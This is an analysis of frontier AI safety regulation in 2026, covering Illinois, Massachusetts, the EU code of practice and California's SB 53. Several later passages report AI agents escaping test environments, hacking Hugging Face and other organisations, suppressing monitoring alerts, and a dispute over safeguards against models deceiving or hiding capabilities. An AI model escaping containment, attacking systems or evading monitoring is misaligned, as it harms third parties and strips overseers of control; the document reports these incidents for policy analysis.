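OpenAI endorsed SB 315 the same week, and a spokesperson promised to do everything possible to get it enacted. This appears to be the first time OpenAI had endorsed third-party audits in a state bill, according to Transformer. OpenAI has since called the law "one of the strongest frontier AI safety laws", according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*.

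### Did advocates produce the endorsement?

Advocates and academics helped make SB 3444 an embarrassment, but so did Anthropic, OpenAI's main competitor. OpenAI also could have stopped supporting SB 3444 without supporting anything else.

Nathan Calvin of Encode told POLITICO that he was pleasantly surprised by OpenAI's endorsement of the audits because, by his account, OpenAI had weakened New York's RAISE Act, largely by pressing Hochul to align it with California's law. His surprise suggests that advocates had not persuaded OpenAI to endorse the audits. But the Secure AI Project was more prominent in Illinois than Encode, so Calvin may not have been involved in the talks.

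The timing suggests a wider change at OpenAI. In the same week, according to Transformer, the company distanced itself from Leading the Future, the political fund its president had helped finance. It also supported an international body to govern AI and asked the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation to develop auditing standards. Advocates in one state capital can't have caused all of that. Transformer wondered whether Lehane was just "reading the room" or OpenAI had a new appreciation of the risks.

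Advocates could have had a more modest kind of leverage. OpenAI wanted a third large state to adopt the same rules as California and New York. By mid-May, SB 315, the Illinois bill most likely to do this, required audits, so OpenAI had to accept them or oppose the closest available match. If the Secure AI Project or its allies put the audits in the bill, they changed OpenAI's options, even if they persuaded no one. No public document shows who added the audits.

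The endorsement of SB 315 by Build American AI, the advocacy arm of Leading the Future, did not affect the vote. The group announced its support only after the legislature had passed the bill, according to Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring*.

### Matching laws or stronger ones

Lehane calls OpenAI's strategy "reverse federalism". He told POLITICO in *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy* that he wanted large states to "mirror each other" and so create a national standard without Congress. He counted California and New York as successes and named Illinois as the next target. Counting California is generous, because OpenAI never endorsed SB 53 there.

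OpenAI's *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* presents the three laws as a set in which California supplied the disclosure rules, New York showed that another state could adopt them, and Illinois added independent verification. OpenAI calls these the essential elements of a national standard and warns that going further risks "policy creep" and a patchwork of state laws. The Illinois law prevents a patchwork of local rules because it stops cities and counties from regulating AI, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) points out.

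Anthropic wants later laws to be stronger than earlier ones. After the House vote, its head of state policy, Cesar Fernandez, said that Illinois had set a new standard and that he hoped other states and the federal government would build on it. Anthropic has also argued that states should adopt stricter rules while there is no federal standard.

A company that wants states to pass identical laws is an ally to outside advocates in the second or third state to act, but an opponent in the first state that tries something new. Jonathan Iwry, who studies AI accountability at the University of Pennsylvania, worried that modest rules like those in SB 315 could become the long-term norm instead of a first step. Reverse federalism would make that more likely.

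However, OpenAI has changed its idea of the standard. In August 2025 it asked California to treat companies that had signed the EU code as compliant. By summer 2026 it counted yearly audits among the essential elements. One change of position isn't enough to show a pattern, but if OpenAI keeps objecting to new rules and then defending them as part of the common framework, advocates could raise the standard by winning one state at a time.

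OpenAI sometimes wants states to go beyond their existing rules. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, reports that on 21 August the company asked California to strengthen SB 53. It wanted the law to require developers to monitor new models for serious incidents during training and testing, and to maintain stronger cybersecurity throughout. A month earlier, OpenAI's own models had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

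OpenAI was already paying for such safeguards and said they had required "substantial engineering work". Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, thought the new rules might be necessary but would burden smaller competitors. As with Anthropic's support for SB 53, it's easier for a company to back a rule when its rivals have to make most of the changes.

### Massachusetts: one developer for, two against

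The two strategies conflicted in Massachusetts, where the state Senate voted in July 2026 to require leading developers to let independent evaluators assess the catastrophic risks of their frontier models at least every 120 days. Ryan (2026), in *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown*, describes the evaluations as a first for a US state. The evaluators would look for ways a model could contribute to a disaster that killed or seriously injured at least 50 people or caused $1 billion in property damage. They would not have to follow the developer's guidelines. The findings would be public, but the state couldn't use them to stop a company from developing a model. The proposal also includes a yearly compliance review much like the Illinois audit.

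| | Illinois audit | Massachusetts evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| How often | Yearly, from 2028 | At least every 120 days |
| What outsiders assess | Whether the company follows its own framework and makes the required disclosures | Whether the model could contribute to a catastrophe |
| What the public sees | Redacted audit report | The findings |
| Anthropic | Supports | Supports |
| OpenAI | Supports | Opposes |
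| Status in early December 2026 | Law | Passed by the Senate only |

Anthropic called the Massachusetts proposal "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country". OpenAI opposed it and wanted the state to follow Illinois. Donnie Fowler, OpenAI's head of state policy, said that inconsistency between states "just means confusion". He compared the Illinois audit to a yearly car inspection and the Massachusetts evaluations to taking the engine apart and rebuilding it. OpenAI also argued that frequent reviews would delay models that could help defend against cyberattacks. This objection is serious if developers have to hold back a release until each review is finished.

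Fowler's comments appeared on 20 August, the day before OpenAI asked California for stricter rules, so the company's complaint about Massachusetts can't be only that one state would be ahead of the others. It may also dislike this particular rule, which would let outsiders publish their own judgement of how dangerous its models are.

Google sided with OpenAI, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*. Two developers had split from the trade groups in Illinois, but Anthropic is the only frontier developer known to support the evaluations in Massachusetts, where opponents can quote Google and OpenAI, two of its largest competitors.

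The sponsor, Senator Barry Finegold, said at an Axios event that AI regulation should be a federal priority but that states should put safeguards in place in the meantime (Moberg 2026, *Massachusetts lawmaker says AI growth and guardrails can coexist*). Anthropic's logo was on the backdrop.

The evaluation requirement is one section of a large economic development bill. The House passed its version 148–2 on 8 July without any rules on frontier AI. On 24 July the Senate replaced the text with its own, which included the requirement. The House rejected the replacement, and on 30 July both chambers sent the bill to a conference committee of three senators and three representatives to negotiate a common text. *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* (Mendelsohn, 2026) reports that the committee still had no agreement on 3 December.

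Formal sessions used to end in July, but new rules let legislators hold one later to vote on a bill that comes out of conference, as Healy (2026) explains in *July 31 isn't the hard deadline anymore*. The bill dies if it hasn't passed by 5 January 2027. Finegold is one of the negotiators, which should help keep the evaluations in the bill. But the House's lead negotiator, Aaron Michlewitz, has said that legislators might not finish all twelve bills in conference. Governor Maura Healey would also have to agree. She left the evaluations out of her original proposal and has been trying to attract AI companies to the state.

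If the evaluations become law, a strict rule will have passed despite opposition from two frontier developers. That would be good news for outside advocates, but it wouldn't prove that they needed Anthropic's support, since the legislature might have acted without any developer's backing. If the committee keeps the yearly review and drops the evaluations, the result will be close to what OpenAI asked for. That would be the best evidence so far that states go no further than most large developers will accept.

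The failure of the whole bill would reveal much less, because the negotiators could deadlock over any of its many provisions unrelated to AI, including housing reforms.

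## The EU code of practice: what a developer's signature adds

In California and Illinois, advocates wanted developers' support while legislators were still deciding what to pass. The European Union asked developers to sign its voluntary code of practice in 2025, a year after the binding AI Act became law, so the Act's passage can't have depended on their signatures. But a signature could still affect how much the Act requires in practice and how easily officials can enforce it.

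### What the Act requires of everyone

Policymakers first meant the Act to cover only applications of AI, such as systems that generate credit scores. They added the underlying models after the launch of ChatGPT in 2022, according to Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* Late in 2023 France, Germany and Italy argued that the companies that make the models should regulate themselves, while the European Parliament insisted on binding duties. The final Act has binding duties but leaves much of the detail to codes of practice.

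Article 53 requires every provider, the Act's word for a company that puts a model on the market, to keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content it used for training. Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk", roughly those that took at least 10^25 computing operations to train, a tenth of the threshold in SB 53. Their providers must evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and the buildings and machines that house it, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026).

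The safety duties are short and vague. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #59* calls them ambiguous, citing, for example, the duty to assess and mitigate risks. An engineer can't tell from that phrase which tests to run or how much risk is too much. Article 56 therefore directs the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the rules on models, to encourage codes of practice that spell out both sets of duties.

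The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, while companies have until 2027 to bring older models into line, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act obligations officially enter into force in EU*. The Commission couldn't punish anyone until 2 August 2026. It can now fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains. It can also order independent evaluations of a model, with access to the source code, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

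### What the code adds to the Act

Two of the code's three chapters correspond to Article 53. The transparency chapter provides a standard form for documenting a model, and the copyright chapter sets out what a copyright policy should contain. The safety and security chapter corresponds to Article 55.

A company that signs the safety chapter must write a safety framework, as large developers must under SB 53, but the chapter gives more detail on how the company should run itself. One commitment, described in the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), requires a signatory to assign responsibility for overseeing risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring the work on them, and providing assurance. The people given these responsibilities must have enough staff, money, information and computing power.

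The chapter also requires independent outside evaluations, including after a model's release. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a study of outside assessment at AI companies, notes that signatories need these evaluations only if they can find qualified assessors. There are few qualified assessors, so this exception could be large. Even so, the commitment the study describes is stronger than anything in the final text of SB 53 or the RAISE Act.

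Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were on the code's first list of signatories on 1 August 2025. Four weeks later, California's SB 53 lost its audit requirement, even though the audits were narrower than the code's outside evaluations. The timing suggests that large developers will accept outside scrutiny when they would otherwise have to prove their compliance to a regulator in some other way, whereas in California the alternative was no audit.

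### Who wrote the code and what they heard

The independent experts who drafted the code, including deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, led four working groups and published drafts for comment. Digital Watch's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) reproduces their statement on the third draft, which gave participants and observers until 30 March 2025 to send written feedback.

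Article 56 gives developers a slightly larger role than everyone else in drawing up a code. The AI Office may invite all providers to take part, while civil society groups, academics and others "may support the process".

Many companies wanted the code simplified, delayed, or both. Kroet reports in *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* that large technology companies and the heads of European firms criticised the drafting and said they needed more time. OpenAI asked for compliance to be "as simple and streamlined as possible" for start-ups, according to ITPro's *Meta isn’t playing ball with the EU on the AI Act*.

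Meta complained that the code went far beyond the Act. Others made the same complaint, though not all about the same provisions. An April 2025 article on the legal blog Verfassungsblog objected to copyright measures in the draft, such as a duty to forbid certain uses of a model in its terms and conditions. It argued that neither the Act nor EU copyright law contained these requirements. The requirements might be reasonable, the article said, but the experts drafting the code were supposed to clarify the law, and adding to it would bypass the legislature.

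Civil society groups disagreed about which risks mattered most. Bertuzzi describes one tradition focused on discrimination, privacy and other fundamental rights, and another focused on weapons, massive cyberattacks and loss of control. The second did better in the drafting. Despite protests from rights groups, the third draft moved large-scale discrimination from the list of risks every signatory had to assess to a list of further risks to consider.

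The disagreement has continued into enforcement. In August 2026 Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, told Bertuzzi that the Commission shouldn't spend all its resources on cyberattacks and loss of control. The code therefore wasn't a single win for all outside advocates. It gave safety groups much of what they wanted and rights groups less.

Developers may have influenced the text before any of them signed. The experts knew that the code would look like a failure if no large company signed it, so they had a reason to avoid commitments that companies would refuse. This would be another case of the anticipatory influence Dür describes. Comparing each draft with the comments on the previous one would help test whether it occurred.

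In a more visible concession, shortly before companies had to decide, the Commission clarified that they could sign some chapters and not others, according to MLex's *Meta won't sign EU AI Act code of practice* (2025).

### What changes when a company signs

A senior executive signs a form and emails it to the AI Office, and the Commission adds the company to a public list. The company can then cite the code as evidence that it complies with Articles 53 and 55, except for the duties covered by any chapter it leaves out.

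The Commission focuses on whether a signatory is following the code, instead of working out from the Act's general wording what the company should be doing. According to the Commission's answers to questions about signing, the AI Office would at first treat signatories that hadn't put everything in place immediately as acting in good faith. The AI Office also chairs a taskforce of signatories that tries to keep their readings of the code consistent.

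In principle, the Commission could find that a company had signed and followed the code but still broken the Act. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, says that codes of this kind have limited legal effect and grant no "presumption of conformity", which would require regulators to assume that a company was obeying the Act unless they could show otherwise. This contradicts *Frontier AI Auditing*, which asserts that following the code gives a developer that presumption.

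A company that doesn't sign the code has the same legal duties as one that does, but it must tell the AI Office which measures it has taken and why they satisfy the Act. The Commission suggests a gap analysis, in which the company compares its measures with those in the code. It also warns non-signatories to expect more requests for information and for access to their models, because officials will know less about what those companies are doing.

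| | Signatory | Non-signatory |
|---|---|---|
| Duties under the Act | Article 53, plus Article 55 for the most advanced models | The same |
| How the company shows compliance | By following the code | By other adequate means, which it must explain |
| What the AI Office mainly checks | Whether the company follows the code | Whether the company's own measures satisfy the Act |
| Requests for information and model access | Probably fewer | Probably more |
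| Maximum fine | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The same |
| Changing its mind | Can withdraw at any time | Can sign at any time |

The maximum fine is the same for developers that signed the code and those that did not, but signatories expected smaller fines in practice (Bertuzzi, 2025, *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*).

Signatures are also easy to undo. The AI Office will review the code at least every two years, and companies can decide whether to sign each new version. This gives developers some leverage over updates. If the next version is much stricter, they can refuse to sign it and go back to explaining their own compliance methods, which is inconvenient but manageable for a company with many lawyers.

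### Who signed and who didn't

Most of the large Western developers signed all three chapters of the code. One version of the European Commission's list has 21 full signatories and another has 28. Both include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral.

xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it has to show in other ways that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright. One might have expected a company that wanted the lightest possible burden to do the opposite, since the safety chapter asks for the most work. xAI's choice suggests that the safety commitments weren't the hardest part of the code for every developer to accept.

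Meta refused to sign the code on 18 July 2025. Its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, said that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI" and that the code created legal uncertainties for developers. In that statement, he didn't explain why Meta couldn't sign one or two chapters, as xAI did.

The leading Chinese developers, including Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek, haven't signed either, according to the Wikipedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. They still have to obey the Act if they offer their models in the EU.

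American companies were under some pressure to sign the code, though the US government exaggerated when it accused the Commission of forcing them. Meta refused and still sells its products in Europe. But a company that didn't sign still had to obey the Act, and it would have to devise its own method of complying and face more questions. Most of the pressure to sign came from the Act, which the developers' signatures had not helped create.

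Signing also had uses outside Europe, such as supporting OpenAI's request for an exemption in California.

### Could the Commission have enforced a code that nobody signed?

When the code came out, the Commission could have given it "general validity" throughout the EU whether or not any company had signed. Under the original wording of Article 56, it could do this by approving the code through an implementing act, a detailed rule that it adopts under an existing law after a vote by the member states' representatives. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 56* shows the old and new wording together, and the old text doesn't require any company to have signed first.

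It isn't clear what general validity would have achieved. The Act lets a provider show compliance by other adequate means, so even a code with general validity would probably have been only one of several ways to do so. The Commission doesn't seem to have used its power to grant general validity. Instead, it and the AI Board, which represents the member states, assessed the code and declared it adequate. The July 2026 amendment then removed the power a few days before enforcement began.

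Article 56 also allowed the Commission to write common rules for the duties in Articles 53 and 55 if no code was ready by 2 August 2025, or if the AI Office found the code inadequate. Those rules would have applied to companies whether or not they had signed a code. Developers who wanted some influence over the details therefore had a good reason to let the experts finish the code.

This threat would have been harder to use against a finished, well-written code that no one had signed. The main test of adequacy is whether the code covers the duties in the Act, which doesn't depend on signatures. The Commission and the Board must also evaluate whether participants are achieving the code's objectives, so they might have argued that a code with no participants was achieving none of them. But that argument would have been awkward to make about a text they had just commissioned, and companies could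 have challenged it in court.

Even if no company had signed the code, the Commission could have enforced the Act and used the code to judge compliance. It already does something like this with companies that didn't sign. According to MLex, the Commission calls the code the benchmark for showing compliance.

Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, saw the AI Office's first formal requests for information in August 2026. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, he writes that they showed the office expected providers to be either signatories of the code or "complying with its three chapters another way". If he is right, officials expect non-signatories to achieve much the same result as signatories by other means, so the code's importance does not depend solely on developers having signed it.

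The signatures probably still made a difference in three ways. First, they save officials work, which matters because the AI Office has few experts and competes with the companies for staff. Without signatories, it would have had to learn and judge each large developer's own method of compliance.

Signatures also make the code a more persuasive standard. Meta can't easily say that a safety measure is impossible when Google and OpenAI have promised to carry it out. Illinois legislators had the same advantage over the trade groups when OpenAI and Anthropic accepted audits.

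The signatures matter most where the code goes further than the Act. If Meta is right that some measures do, a company that hasn't signed can refuse them, and the Commission may have no legal way to require them. Outside evaluation could be one of these measures. The Act requires providers of the most advanced models to evaluate them, but the summaries of Article 55 from Nemko Digital and the Commission don't mention outside evaluators. A signature may therefore turn a vague legal duty into a specific promise of outside evaluation.

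No single company's signature was necessary. Meta's refusal didn't stop the Commission from adopting the code as its benchmark, and a refusal by Anthropic or Microsoft alone probably wouldn't have either. A joint refusal by all the American developers would have been much more serious, because officials would have had to enforce an untested law against the whole American industry while the US government backed the industry. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament, told Bertuzzi that Washington might treat enforcement as an attack on American commercial interests even now, when most of those companies have signed.

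The July 2026 amendment to the Act postponed the rules on high-risk AI systems, such as those in medical or industrial products, to December 2027 and August 2028. One stated reason was that technical standards and other guidance weren't ready. The rules on general-purpose models, which had a finished code, took effect on time. This suggests that having a usable text mattered a good deal. It is less clear that the signatures did, though it would have been easier to argue for delaying these rules too if every large developer had rejected the code.

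### Do signatories follow the safety chapter?

Little public evidence shows what a developer's signature adds, and much of it comes from the companies or the Commission. On 31 July 2026, two days before enforcement began, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) reported that OpenAI had described how its practices matched the code. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* says that most of the relevant companies have signed the code and "are implementing" it. But the Commission gives no details about any company, and it helped create the code and wants it to succeed.

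*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, which scores developers on how much they disclose, found that signatories scored 11.2 points higher on average than non-signatories. Most of the gap came from what they disclosed about how people use their models after release. The researchers thought the EU's rules had so far had little effect. The code appeared midway through their work, and the Commission couldn't yet fine anyone. Companies that were already fairly open may have been more willing to sign, in which case the gap would have existed without the code. The index measures transparency in general, so it doesn't show whether a company followed the code's safety chapter.

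*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that Google's latest safety framework discusses the risk of harmful manipulation, which the code lists as a systemic risk. Google might have added it for its own reasons, but this is the kind of change one would expect from a signatory adjusting its practices to match the code.

Developers have a weaker record on the Act's transparency duties. Digital Watch's *AI firms fall short of EU transparency rules on training data* reports that several major developers were slow to describe their training data and that their disclosures were vague. Article 53 imposes these duties on developers whether or not they signed the code, so the problem isn't specific to signatories or non-signatories.

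It may also be unclear what following the safety chapter requires. In October 2026, more than a year after the code appeared, the Commission published the report on risk responsibilities to explain how companies should interpret a single commitment. The report includes a detailed checklist for assigning the four jobs because this part was found to need the most clarification. A company could honestly believe it was keeping this commitment while the AI Office believed it wasn't.

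Signing the safety chapter didn't ensure that OpenAI and Anthropic could contain their own models. In the summer of 2026, after both companies had signed, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, and Anthropic's Claude reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. These incidents don't prove that either company broke its commitments, because a company can assess a risk carefully and still get it wrong.

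The two companies told EU officials about the incidents, according to JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies to combat deepfakes* (2026). The Act's duty to report serious incidents is meant to ensure such disclosure, though OpenAI's break-in was already public and would have been hard to hide.

### What the Commission has done since August 2026

The European Commission prefers to begin with what it calls technical compliance dialogues, which it held with developers for a year before it could fine them. It uses its formal powers when the dialogues aren't enough. It has also set up confidential channels for whistleblowers and for companies that build products on other developers' models, according to its *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

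On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026). Many of the questions concerned copyright and training data. Some developers of the most advanced models also had to answer questions about security, including how they would stop people or other AI systems from stealing a model. The Commission also asked what access they gave to outside evaluators and whether they acted on the evaluators' recommendations, questions that seem closer to the code's terms than to the Act's.

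The requests could have shown whether signatories get lighter treatment, but the Commission didn't name the recipients. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said some developers didn't receive the security questions because officials had already been in close contact with them. If most of those developers were signatories, the Commission was keeping its promise to ask signatories for less. But they may equally have been the companies with the most urgent problems.

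OpenAI and Anthropic signed the code but still face scrutiny from the Commission. In October it sent both companies further requests about the break-ins. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that, according to people who spoke to Bloomberg, the Commission now plans formal investigations that could open in December 2026 or January 2027. A Commission spokesperson said only that officials were assessing the two companies' replies.

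Meta refused to sign the code. Borak mentions a hacking incident that involved one of Meta's models too, but Stanciuc reports no plan to investigate the company. Meta's incident may have been less serious, or the Commission may know less about it, so this doesn't show that refusing to sign is safer. Meta also doesn't seem to have published a detailed account of how it complies with the safety duties, so outsiders can't tell whether its approach is stricter or weaker than the code.

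Regardless of the code, the investigations could fail because the Act exempts research and both companies' models escaped during tests. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers such cases, and lawyers in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) disputed its reach. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents might still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

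If the exemption does apply, the signatures probably won't replace the legal duty it removes. The Commission could tell OpenAI or Anthropic that the company had broken its commitments, and could stop accepting the code as evidence that the company complies. But it can fine a company only for breaking the Act.

Much will also depend on the Commission's capacity and willingness to enforce the Act. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026), published by the Future of Life Institute, reported in October that the Commission was facing criticism at home for enforcing the Act too slowly and with too few resources. Developers can't supply those resources by signing a code, and advocates may get more from pressing the Commission to hire evaluators than from persuading Meta to sign.

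## SB 53 in force: duties on developers that had not endorsed it

SB 53 has applied to every large developer since 1 January 2026, and developers can't opt out of it as they could with the EU's code of practice. Anthropic was the only frontier developer to endorse the bill before Newsom signed it. How OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI comply is a better test of whether the law works than how Anthropic does, because they have to follow rules they hadn't endorsed.

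### What the companies published

xAI had a safety framework ready before the law took effect. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), last updated on 30 December, covers the risks from developing and releasing its Grok models and states that it complies with SB 53. The day before, xAI had sued California over a different law, which requires developers to disclose their training data. The company called that law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). So a developer that was willing to fight disclosure in court accepted SB 53. This may be because companies write their own frameworks under SB 53 and can leave out trade secrets, as Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* points out.

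OpenAI already had a voluntary safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. In May 2026 it added a Frontier Governance Framework, written to comply with legislation, according to the website TensorFeed. Anthropic had similarly published a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 in December 2025 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document.

Having a voluntary policy alongside the document SB 53 requires may weaken the law. Wiener had argued that SB 53 would turn companies' promises into legal duties, but a company can now put its more ambitious promises in the voluntary policy, which it may revise at any time. The effect depends on how much the two documents differ. The law still limits what a company can say about its voluntary policy, because it bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier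 Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains.

The law's effect on Google and Meta is harder to see. Google had a Frontier Safety Framework before SB 53 took effect. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that a developer can meet the law's disclosure duty for new models with a system card, the safety report that companies often publish with a release. A company that was fairly transparent in 2025 may have had little to change.

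According to a California State Assembly analysis, SB 53 also sets no particular standards for these frameworks and simply requires developers to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks. Having a framework is therefore weak evidence that a company is being careful.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026 a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53. OpenAI had just released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model to reach "high" cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the framework required special safeguards to stop such models from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. The Midas Project said OpenAI didn't appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release.

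OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. In its view, a model needs the safeguards only if it combines high cybersecurity risk with long-range autonomy (the ability to work independently for long periods), and GPT-5.3-Codex didn't have that autonomy. The company called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify it in the safety report published with the model. It also said it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy, so it had relied on proxy tests and its experts' judgement.

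The Midas Project answered that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, and that OpenAI should have fixed any unclear wording before the release. Nathan Calvin of Encode, one of the bill's sponsors, had read the documents and didn't find them ambiguous.

If OpenAI's reading is right, it didn't break the law. But the company had written the framework rule in question, interpreted it and run the tests that determined whether it applied. OpenAI could also have easily avoided the dispute by changing its framework, which SB 53 allows as long as the developer publishes the change. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the possible violation "especially embarrassing" because the law requires so little.

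The dispute gives other developers a reason to write vaguer frameworks. The Midas Project had a case only because OpenAI's policy was fairly specific about when a model needed extra safeguards. The audits that Wiener removed from SB 53 would have checked for vague passages, which might have limited this problem.

The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, but it would not confirm or deny an investigation. California doesn't appear to have fined anyone under SB 53.

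### What the attorney general can do

Under SB 53, Attorney General Rob Bonta can seek a fine if a large developer fails to publish a required document, report an incident or follow its own framework, or if it makes a misleading statement. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any company covered by these penalties. Bad publicity and the cost of an investigation are probably bigger deterrents.

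Small fines might even encourage a company to stay quiet. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) argues that developers may rationally ignore rules on disclosing training data if obeying would expose them to more serious liability under copyright or privacy law. The same reasoning applies to safety incidents, because a full report could help victims sue.

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) is more optimistic. It accepts that a developer could understate the risks of its internal models if no outsider can check, but argues that the incentive to mislead is weak because the company's reports create a written record that regulators can revisit if the claims prove false.

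Bonta's office has been preparing to do more of this work. In late 2025 he announced plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists" (Cease, Weaver and colleagues, *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*, 2025). He also has separate leverage over OpenAI, which accepted binding security commitments when he cleared its restructuring in 2025, including an internal committee that reviews each model's safety and security (Shopifreaks, *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

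### Why the state's suit relies on other laws

On 16 November Bonta sued OpenAI over the July 2026 incident in which its agents escaped from testing and broke into another company's systems. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* is brought under the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law, not SB 53. Barmann (2026), in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'*, identifies the same two grounds. SB 53 could still come up in court, because the Unfair Competition Law can be used to enforce other statutes. But Bonta's main accusations, that OpenAI tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about its precautions, don't depend on it.

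One likely reason is that SB 53 didn't cover the break-in. *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the incident triggered no disclosure rule and that OpenAI revealed it voluntarily. Wiener had narrowed the definition of a reportable incident before the bill passed, and most of the remaining categories require someone to be hurt.

The other laws also allow remedies beyond a capped fine. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. Penalties under the Unfair Competition Law are only $2,500 per violation, but 400 violations would equal SB 53's maximum penalty for a single violation. The total could be far higher if a court counted each misled customer as a separate violation.

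Bonta said when he announced the suit that the law was simple: "don't build or test things that can hurt people without proper safeguards". The legislature left that rule out of SB 53, and Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which came much closer to it. Bonta is asking a court to find such a duty in older, general laws, and the court may decide it isn't there.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit appeared to single out the company over a challenge every major AI lab had identified. He said that since the incident OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards and published technical and independent reports, and that it would keep working with Bonta's office.

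Bonta disputes the claim of cooperation. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports his accusation that OpenAI answered subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. The complaint alleges that the company admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. If these claims are accurate, neither the subpoenas nor the confidential summaries that SB 53 requires gave the state a full account.

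Some of these events might have been reportable under SB 53, which can require a report when a model, outside a test, deceives its developer to get around monitoring. Bonta says OpenAI disclosed in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI reported anything under the law, because the Office of Emergency Services won't publish anonymised summaries until 2027, according to Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow*.

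### OpenAI asks for a stricter law

On 21 August, almost three months before Bonta sued, OpenAI had asked California to close part of this gap. Constantin describes OpenAI as the first major lab to call for changes to SB 53. That's true of the period after the law took effect, though Anthropic had said in its endorsement that the bill was too weak in places.

OpenAI wants developers to watch during training and testing for conduct that could get past another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. That would cover the July break-in, but not agents taking control of OpenAI's own systems, which Bonta alleges also happened. OpenAI's other request, for stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development, might help prevent such incidents but wouldn't require anyone to report them.

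The July incident is the most obvious explanation for the request. OpenAI was already facing criticism, and Bonta later said his office had been involved from the start, so the company had good reason to look cooperative. Advocates had spent years asking for stricter rules, but they had not gotten OpenAI to propose any for California. The law hadn't changed by mid-November, when *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) reviewed the state's AI rules.

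### Newsom's order and the unfinished work

On 18 September Newsom issued an executive order that went well beyond OpenAI's request. According to Moses, it directed state agencies to develop recommendations on mandatory independent checks, auditors embedded in companies, emergency shutdown ("kill switches") and wider incident reporting. The recommendations were due on 16 November, the day Moses wrote, and weren't yet public.

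Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns on AI policy, argued in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that disclosure may come too late when a danger is unexpected, so the government also needs legal powers to respond quickly. Emergency shutdown would address this weakness. The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, prefers SB 53 as it is because disclosure rules leave companies more room to experiment.

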